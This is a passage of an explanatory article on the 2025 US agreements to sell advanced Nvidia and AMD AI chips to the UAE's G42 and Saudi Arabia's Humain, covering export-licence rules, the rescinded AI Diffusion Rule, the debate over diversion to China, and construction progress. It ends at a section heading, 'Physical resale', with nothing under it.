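# The 2025 dispute over AI chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

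## US chip export rules and the Gulf before May 2025

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced agreements allowing the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to buy very large numbers of advanced American AI chips. Officials and chip executives argued that the sales would tie the Gulf to American technology and keep out Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. Security experts, Democrats and some Republicans objected that China could obtain the chips or use their computing power, and that the United States was giving up control of a strategic asset.

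Each sale of AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia needed the US government's permission. The Commerce Department first wrote this requirement for China, then extended it to the Gulf in 2023 through a list related to missile technology. In January 2025 the department made the requirement part of a worldwide system of caps, but it dropped the caps two days before companies had to comply with them.

### Chips, computing power and licences

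An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. In its brief on the Gulf agreements, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes these chips as specialised semiconductors optimised for parallel computation, which means they carry out many calculations at once. Most of the chips in this dispute come from the American company Nvidia, including the GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip mentioned often below. Data centres link thousands of these chips together. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute" and measures it in chips or in megawatts of data centre capacity.

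In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, made the case for treating compute as a strategic resource. It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Chips are also easier to control than trained models because they have to be physically shipped, while a model is a file that a thief can copy in full.

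US export rules can also cover chips made abroad, including Nvidia's, most of which are made in Taiwan. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, a foreign-made chip falls under US export law if it was made using listed American technology or software, or in a plant that was itself built using them. Chips shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can therefore need the same US license as chips shipped from California.

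The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of sensitive technology, chiefly through the Commerce Department, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence, or official permission, to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case judgement. BIS also publishes licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for shipments that meet set terms.

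A licence can carry conditions. For example, in January 2026 BIS published a rule in the Federal Register for certain chip sales to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its customers rigorously to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The January 2025 rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required buyers under one licence exception to sign a certification that, without BIS's consent, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside a short list of allies or rent them to such companies for training the most powerful models.

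Promises about renting mattered because, until November 2026, US export controls did not generally bar a foreign data centre from giving a Chinese company remote access to chips it could not buy without a licence. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A licence condition could still prohibit such access for a particular batch of chips.

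### How the Gulf came under the licence requirement

The first US export controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended them to every destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, effective 17 November 2023. Country Groups are the lists in the US export rules that determine how strictly BIS treats exports to a country. A:5 contains the most favoured countries. Countries are placed in D:1 over national security concerns, in D:4 over missile technology, and in D:5 if they are under a US arms embargo, as China is.

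The UAE was on the D:3 and D:4 lists, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* records, until BIS moved it to A:5 in July 2026. A classification about missiles therefore brought the UAE under a rule about AI chips. Saudi Arabia appears with Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt and others in a list of affected countries that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) drew up for its clients. BIS's concern, however, was diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that the United States has not approved. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* describes the added countries as having a heightened risk of diversion to China and gives the UAE as an example.

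The new requirement was mild on paper. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those places. For China, the presumption was denial. The 2023 rule let American officials see who was buying chips for the Gulf and decide on what terms.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to replace case-by-case judgement on chip exports with numerical rules. Its AI Diffusion Rule, released on 13 January 2025, divided countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier held Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. The middle tier held every other country, including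 the UAE, Saudi Arabia and many American partners.

Sales to the 18 allies faced no restriction. For the middle tier, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described several routes, each with its own limit:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit, in advanced chips of early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 chips, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
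| Ordinary sales | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if its government signed a technology security agreement with Washington |
| A "national" trusted company, with headquarters in any country not of concern | 320,000 over two years |
| A "universal" trusted company, with headquarters in a close ally or the United States | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing capacity |

The rule set its caps in "total processing performance" rather than number of chips. This is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The small-order allowance was 26.9 million of these units a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 chips at 15,800 units each. A chip with twice the performance used up twice as much of the allowance, so the caps would have allowed fewer of the newer Blackwell chips than the headline chip counts.

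The rule was also looser than the headline cap of 50,000 chips suggests. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that a trusted company had its own allocation, separate from its country's. If a Gulf state signed an agreement and its leading AI company won trusted status, it could in principle have received the equivalent of 420,000 chips, not counting any that American cloud companies installed there. The 50,000 cap applied only to those who made no security commitments. To win trusted status, a company had to satisfy BIS about its ownership, staff, supply chain and cybersecurity, among other things.

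The Biden White House gave two kinds of reasons for these rules, and they conflicted slightly. It wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails", which meant exporting chips. It also wanted to stop smuggling, raise security standards and keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States, which meant exporting fewer chips or setting stricter terms. The Trump administration kept the first aim. CSET quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as saying in July 2025 that the whole world should run on American AI technology. Both administrations were willing to sell chips to the Gulf, but they disagreed about how many to sell and what buyers should have to prove first.

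### The rescission, and what survived it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, ordered enforcement staff not to apply it. The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. The announcement also introduced guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, and ways to guard supply chains against diversion.

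After this, sales of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed American approval. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the narrower licence requirement of 2023 with a single worldwide one for the most powerful chips. BIS stopped enforcing that requirement worldwide but kept enforcing it for the countries that the 2023 rule had covered, those in D:1, D:4 and D:5. These still included Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which was in D:4. The Federal Register notice of July 2026 traces this policy to the May 2025 announcement. BIS also kept the requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever they operate, as *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed.

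Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. In May 2026, a year after enforcement stopped, the GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the law required Commerce to submit to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, in a regulation that also restored the D:1, D:4 and D:5 licence requirement to the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

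Chip exports under the Gulf agreements still needed a US license, but the caps were gone. American officials could now decide how many chips to license for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and on what conditions.

### The buyers

The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) describes him as controlling the company. Microsoft has held a minority stake in G42 since 2024. The dispute also involves Core42, G42's infrastructure arm, and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI and is also linked to Sheikh Tahnoon.

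G42 had built much of its business with Chinese partners. Huawei supplied its technology infrastructure, according to the November 2023 New York Times report summarised by Gordon. According to the Washington Institute, G42 worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on virus detection and with Sinopharm on vaccine production during the Covid-19 pandemic, and joined BGI again in March 2023 for the Emirati national genome programme. The think tank adds that the UAE's dealings with Huawei went well beyond G42. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers, over American objections.

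Biden officials pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, the New York Times reported, and the CIA produced a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. One member of Congress called for sanctions. Staff of the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority later repeated an allegation that Xiao had once run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. These accusations come from officials and political opponents, and the intelligence behind them is mostly secret. G42 "categorically" denied any connection to the Chinese government or its military industry, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

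The CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with advanced American technology. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Gannon ended up helping the UAE answer Washington's concerns.

G42 seems to have changed course under pressure. BNN Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that during 2023 the company reached an understanding with BIS to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties. In December 2023, three weeks after the new licence requirement took effect, G42 announced that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and use American equipment instead. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, in remarks carried by Fortune (2023). G42 needed American chips and now had to get US approval for them, though the timing does not prove that the licence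 requirement caused the break.

On 16 April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The companies' release, PR Newswire's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024), describes an accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a set of commitments on AI safety and security. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) mentions reports that G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems and that the investment required negotiation with the Biden administration. The administration liked the deal because it removed Huawei, according to Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024).

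There is good evidence that G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment and that the US government welcomed the promise. This is weaker evidence than an inspection confirming the removal, and it does not show what other relationships the company kept in China.

The Saudi buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, the same month the Trump administration announced the agreements, so American officials had no record of the company's conduct to review when they considered what to sell it.

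## The UAE agreement and who would control the computing power

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for the largest AI campus outside the United States. The official announcements did not include a chip count. The figure people then argued over, 500,000 chips a year, came from anonymous sources who had described a draft to reporters.

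### What the governments announced and what the press reported

G42 would build the campus and run it with several American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The site would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and work was starting on the first gigawatt. American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The two governments would work under a new framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, to tighten "know-your-customer" checks, which verify who is renting computing power, and to reserve that power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

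The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists two further Emirati commitments. The UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It would also bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. The detailed security terms were still not public in July 2025, when Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) assessed the deal for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

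The chip numbers come from Reuters and Bloomberg. Two sources told Reuters that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them each year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the other 400,000. Negotiators were still working on the draft and had left the security requirements and the definition of an "advanced" chip to a later working group.

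That definition matters because a fixed number of chips buys more computing power with each new generation. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that Bloomberg's sources put G42's share at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal, about four times what the Biden rule would have allowed it. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell that analysts use as a unit of computing power. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would receive 300,000 chips over three years, so each would have to match between 3.3 and 5 H100s. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) estimates that a GB200, a Blackwell product, matches about 2.5. Bloomberg's sources must therefore have been counting on more powerful chips to come, or on a deal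 that ran past 2027.

### Who would own, operate and use the chips

Under the reported split, American companies would own four-fifths of the chips and run them in their own Gulf data centres. Microsoft, for example, announced in November 2025 that it would send Nvidia's top chips to the UAE as part of a planned $15.2 billion investment there, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

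G42 would keep the remaining fifth for its own cloud business and data centres. Its subsidiary Khazna runs the buildings and Core42 runs the chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. An Emirati company would therefore decide who could rent that computing power, within whatever conditions Washington attached to the licences.

The first large project on the campus, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, mixes the two arrangements. G42 pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, thinks the chips probably belong to G42 and OpenAI will use them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

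Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the May announcement that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services. He wrote on X that Washington would authorise only data centres with "US government-approved" operators and cloud providers, and all six examples he gave were American, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. But an approved operator need not be American, and G42's reported share makes sense only if G42 or a partner could win approval.

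The operator matters because it decides day to day who can use the chips, and it can cut customers off. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Washington has less reason to fear misuse when the operator is American, because it has more tools for dealing with an American company than with a Gulf one. They also caution that American cloud companies can see only part of what their customers do with the chips, and that a host government could in principle seize data centres and pool their chips, though they think this would be hard in practice.

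The Emirati state would also be a large customer. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. Emirati officials were considering where to put facilities that would hold military data. An American operator can keep a Chinese military customer out of such a data centre, but it is much less clear that it could refuse the Emirati armed forces.

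### How large 5 gigawatts is

The number of chips that 5 gigawatts can power depends on how much each one needs, including its share of the power for cooling, networking and other equipment. Humain, the Saudi company, has put the power for about 27,000 chips at 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would power about 1.6 million. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which implies 2 kilowatts each.

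| Planned capacity | Chips at 3.1 kW each | Chips at 2 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate UAE, 200 megawatts | about 64,000 | 100,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | about 320,000 | 500,000 |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | about 1.6 million | 2.5 million |

For comparison, the world's largest AI data centre in May 2025, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, reportedly held around 200,000 H100s. The full UAE campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

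These figures describe planned capacity, not chips that the US government has licensed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported. At 3.1 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 109 megawatts, roughly half the planned capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase and 2% of that of the whole campus.

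If G42 owns all the chips in Stargate UAE, it would need about 320,000 to fill the site, more than three years of its reported allowance. Most of G42's fifth of the chips could then end up in a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle run. G42 would be free to rent out far fewer chips than it owned, at least until the contracts expired.

### The case against the deal

Some well-informed critics supported limited cooperation with the Gulf. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, published a week before the announcement, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) favoured letting American companies build some data centres with partners such as G42, provided that Emirati companies got only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Egan also supports continued partnership, but wants the largest computing clusters to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with smaller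 amounts of computing power going to everyone else.

Their first worry was that the United States would lose leverage. The UAE has a reason to accept American conditions while it needs American chips, but that reason weakens as its stock grows. Egan asks what would happen if the UAE built enough capacity to overtake the United States and no longer needed the partnership. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy tried to estimate how many chips would be dangerous. Tens of thousands over two or three years seemed manageable to them. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on course to have data centres as large as the leading ones, and more than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. Bloomberg's figure for G42 falls in that last range. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*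 reports a similar forecast from an unnamed administration official, that the most powerful AI training site of 2029 could be in the UAE.

The United States keeps some of this leverage after the chips are sold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that AI chips need replacing after only three to five years, so Washington can threaten to withhold the next batch. The threat works only while no one else can supply comparable chips, and only if American officials are willing to carry it out against a partner that has invested heavily in the United States.

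A second worry was theft. A data centre that runs a leading model has to hold its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and a thief could copy them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that sensitive American intellectual property could leak from the Gulf to adversaries. Egan wanted strict cybersecurity and physical security standards for the sites. Georgia Adamson, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offered some evidence that operators take security seriously. She told The Cipher Brief that she had visited one Emirati data centre and found the controls robust in many ways, and that many sites bar Chinese nationals. Her 2025 visit to one site is weak evidence about security at the planned campus, which did not yet exist.

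The UAE could also misuse the chips itself. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists misuse by authoritarian governments among the risks of the deals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accuse both Gulf states of "a disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens" and expect more computing power to strengthen their surveillance and cyber capabilities. Smaller sales would do little to reduce this risk. El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, runs on 44,000 chips, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede that a limit low enough to prevent such work would be impractical when customers can rent clusters of that size remotely. Rules on who uses the chips and for what seem more important for this risk than the total number sold.

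The last objection was economic. American AI companies were already competing for scarce chips, so each chip sold to the Gulf was one an American data centre did not get. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected this harm even if only American companies could build in the Gulf, because cheap energy and capital there would push each company to follow its rivals abroad. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to RAND, compared this with the foreign subsidies that drew flat-screen, semiconductor and solar manufacturing out of the United States. He asked in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* "how much control do you have" when the servers are "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert."

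The argument for building abroad is that the United States could not power all the data centres its companies wanted. According to Egan, new ones in Virginia were waiting four to seven years for a grid connection, and the CFR analysis also describes permits and power as severe constraints on American construction. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the problem was exaggerated, because much of it was regulatory and companies could also build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway. A shortage of power at home is a good reason to build abroad, but the case for choosing Abu Dhabi over Norway rests on the money and speed the UAE was offering.

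### The defence and the Huawei argument

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that he was "genuinely perplexed" that anyone hawkish on China could doubt the benefits of the Gulf deals. He thought a security agreement with verification would easily deal with diversion of the chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, argued that the partnerships would help lock in the American "tech stack" in the region, meaning American chips and the software and services that run on them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also defended the UAE deal, which gives his company its first Stargate site outside the United States.

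The promise of matching investment answers part of the offshoring objection. Reuters' sources said G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it builds in the UAE. The White House's wording is looser and lets the UAE finance a data centre that someone else builds. If that project would have gone ahead anyway, the United States gains little from the match. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that headline investment figures often include work already under way. According to Egan, the UAE had put about $7 billion into OpenAI's American Stargate project before the May agreement. Matching would also not ease a chip shortage, because the American data centre needs chips too.

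The defenders' most important claim was that the Gulf had another supplier, China. "We are no longer the only game in town," Sacks wrote after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon, and added that China was catching up fast. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued that turning the UAE and Saudi Arabia away would leave an opening for China (Soliman (2025)). Oracle had made the same complaint about the Diffusion Rule, which it proposed to rename the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC" (SMIC is China's main chip manufacturer).

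In 2025 Huawei could not have filled an order of this size. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. The UAE's reported allowance was two and a half times that number, and its chips were more powerful. Kessler's estimate carries extra weight because he worked for the administration that was defending the sales. A month later, Egan similarly concluded that China had not yet shown it could make competitive AI chips at scale.

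Huawei had more chips than its Chinese suppliers could make. According to Egan, it had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through a shell company and in violation of export controls. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy still judged that China could not meet its own demand, let alone export chips in bulk. They also noted that Beijing, which usually objects when a country shuns Chinese technology, had not protested when G42 dropped Huawei in 2023.

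The Huawei argument is stronger as a forecast. Egan expects China to export advanced computing power aggressively once it can do so at scale, and switching a data centre from one supplier to another is expensive, so early American sales could keep customers for years. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* already treats China as a viable alternative for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Chinese chips are less advanced, but Beijing does not restrict their export tightly, and China leads in open-source models. A Gulf ministry could manage with such chips to run an existing model, but a company would find it much harder to train one of the world's best models on them, and G42's plans depend on customers that want to do such training. Huawei's production may well have grown since Kessler's estimate, so the estimate does not establish how much Huawei could export in late 2026.

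The forecast of Chinese competition gives Washington a reason to sell early, but it also supports the critics' advice to ask for strict terms while the UAE has no other supplier.

### Construction, and the war with Iran

Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE's first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. That October, G42 expected to finish the first 200 megawatts during 2026 and the full gigawatt within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. In December, the head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala narrowed the date for the first phase to the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

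The war that began in February 2026 exposed Gulf data centres to military attack, a risk largely overlooked in the arguments of May 2025. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people told Reuters that the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

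Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by September the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt would go ahead on the original site with some added protection. The other four would probably be spread around the country instead of built on a single campus, and officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and dates.

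Spreading the chips out would make a record-breaking training cluster in the UAE less likely, because companies prefer to train their largest models on chips that are close together. It would also give American inspectors more sites to visit, some of them underground and next to Emirati military systems.

The first 200 megawatts seem to have missed the third-quarter date. In September, Reuters still described them as due by the end of the year, and on 18 November 2026 Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no computing power in operation. Epoch AI's newest satellite image, by then a year old, showed two partly built halls. Epoch AI estimated that both would be running by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by around January 2028.

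## The Saudi agreement and whether chips could reach China

The Saudi agreement consisted of many company deals rather than a single campus. The deals were part of a $600 billion economic package, according to SemiAnalysis. The largest chip deals involved Humain, a company so new that SemiAnalysis could not yet tell its exact role. Over the next year and a half, Humain's plans grew much faster than its known supply of chips.

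### Humain's plans

On 13 May 2025, Humain and Nvidia announced data centres with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, which would hold several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced chips within five years. The first phase would use 18,000 GB300s (NVIDIA, 2025). The same day, Nvidia's rival AMD and Humain agreed to invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over five years, in computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States" (AMD, 2025). Amazon and Humain planned to spend more than $5 billion on an "AI Zone" in the kingdom, along with cloud services and training.

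The Nvidia figures of 500 megawatts and "several hundred thousand" chips are not very consistent. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by Humain's later plans, 500 megawatts would power about 160,000 chips. Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, it would power only 250,000, so the chip count was probably a loose estimate.

At an investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, Humain raised its target to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips deployed within three years. HUMAIN (2025) included data centres in the United States in that total. Elon Musk's xAI would help launch the first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s, and the two companies would build a larger Saudi site of at least 500 megawatts. Amazon would deploy and manage up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh. Humain described all 150,000 as Nvidia chips, but Amazon (2025) included its own Trainium chips, so some may not count towards the 600,000.

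As in the UAE, American companies would run or use much of the computing power. Humain was also buying from other American suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported a deal for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips and a partnership with the chip startup Groq.

### Promised and delivered chips

In August 2025, Humain expected its first data centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, to open in the second quarter of 2026 with a capacity of up to 100 megawatts. Saudi regulators had approved the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips, but the company still needed American approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). The Commerce Department gave that approval in November, licensing up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain.

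Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first shipment of Nvidia chips on 29 December 2025. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) gives no chip count. On 31 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that its systems were serving Humain's customers. Middle East AI News reported that Amin expected to install 13,000 AMD chips during 2026.

Humain also launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among its first customers. The company said use of the cluster was above 90%, which Middle East AI News took as confirmation that demand exceeded supply. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many chips the cluster has, because a small cluster is easy to fill.

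In October 2026, Humain announced plans to install about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, drawing 84 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain would start with about 6,000 B300s in late 2026 and add about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips in mid-2027. The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 27,000 chips counted towards its earlier targets.

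| Plan | Promised | Known progress by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s first, and up to 500 megawatts in five years | A first shipment of undisclosed size; a cloud service due to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027 |
| AMD, May 2025 | 500 megawatts in five years | First systems running; 13,000 chips due during 2026 |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States in three years | A US licence for up to 35,000; about 27,000 planned for 2026 and 2027 |

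The licence covers about 6% of the 600,000 chips, although Humain needs no export licence for those it installs in the United States. Humain expects its Nvidia cloud to reach 35 megawatts, or 7% of the 500 megawatts promised in May 2025, two years into a five-year plan. Adding the American customer's 50 megawatts would bring the share to 17%.

In November 2026, Humain signed $667 million of financing agreements with a Saudi state fund to buy chips and build power infrastructure, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The company was then aiming for 3 gigawatts by 2030. The state oil company Saudi Aramco had taken a 49% stake in Humain, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%.

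Fortune reports that Aramco has been vocal about using AI models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology. These ties help explain why critics in Washington wanted more than a Saudi promise, although running a Chinese model in Saudi Arabia does not give China computing power.

### The argument over diversion in May 2025

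David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, replied for the administration in Riyadh on the day of the Humain announcements. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters that he called diffusion no risk at all "with a friend like Saudi Arabia" and complained of "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia and AMD sell). Sacks thought verification would be easy because modern AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector could visit the data centre and count the server racks.

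Four days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further, telling Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). He too pointed to the weight of the systems, and added that customers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying Nvidia's products.

Seven Democratic senators and representatives issued a joint statement on 16 May arguing that the deals did not adequately protect American technology. Three days later, eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce. They called the Gulf deals and the end of the Diffusion Rule "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" and urged the administration to reconsider, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic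 Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*. The administration said the UAE agreement contained safeguards, but it had not answered the publication's questions about the Saudi one.

Some Republicans shared the concern. During Trump's Gulf trip, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, chaired by Republican John Moolenaar, introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act. The bill would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips, and chipmakers would have to report diversion, according to Axios. Moolenaar was still pressing for chip controls in November 2026, when he urged Congress to include them in the annual defence bill, Hancock reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026).

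China could obtain American computing power by buying resold chips, renting access to chips over a network, or buying chips through a company abroad. Both sides often spoke of these routes as a single problem, "diversion," although counting racks helps mainly against resale.

### Physical resale

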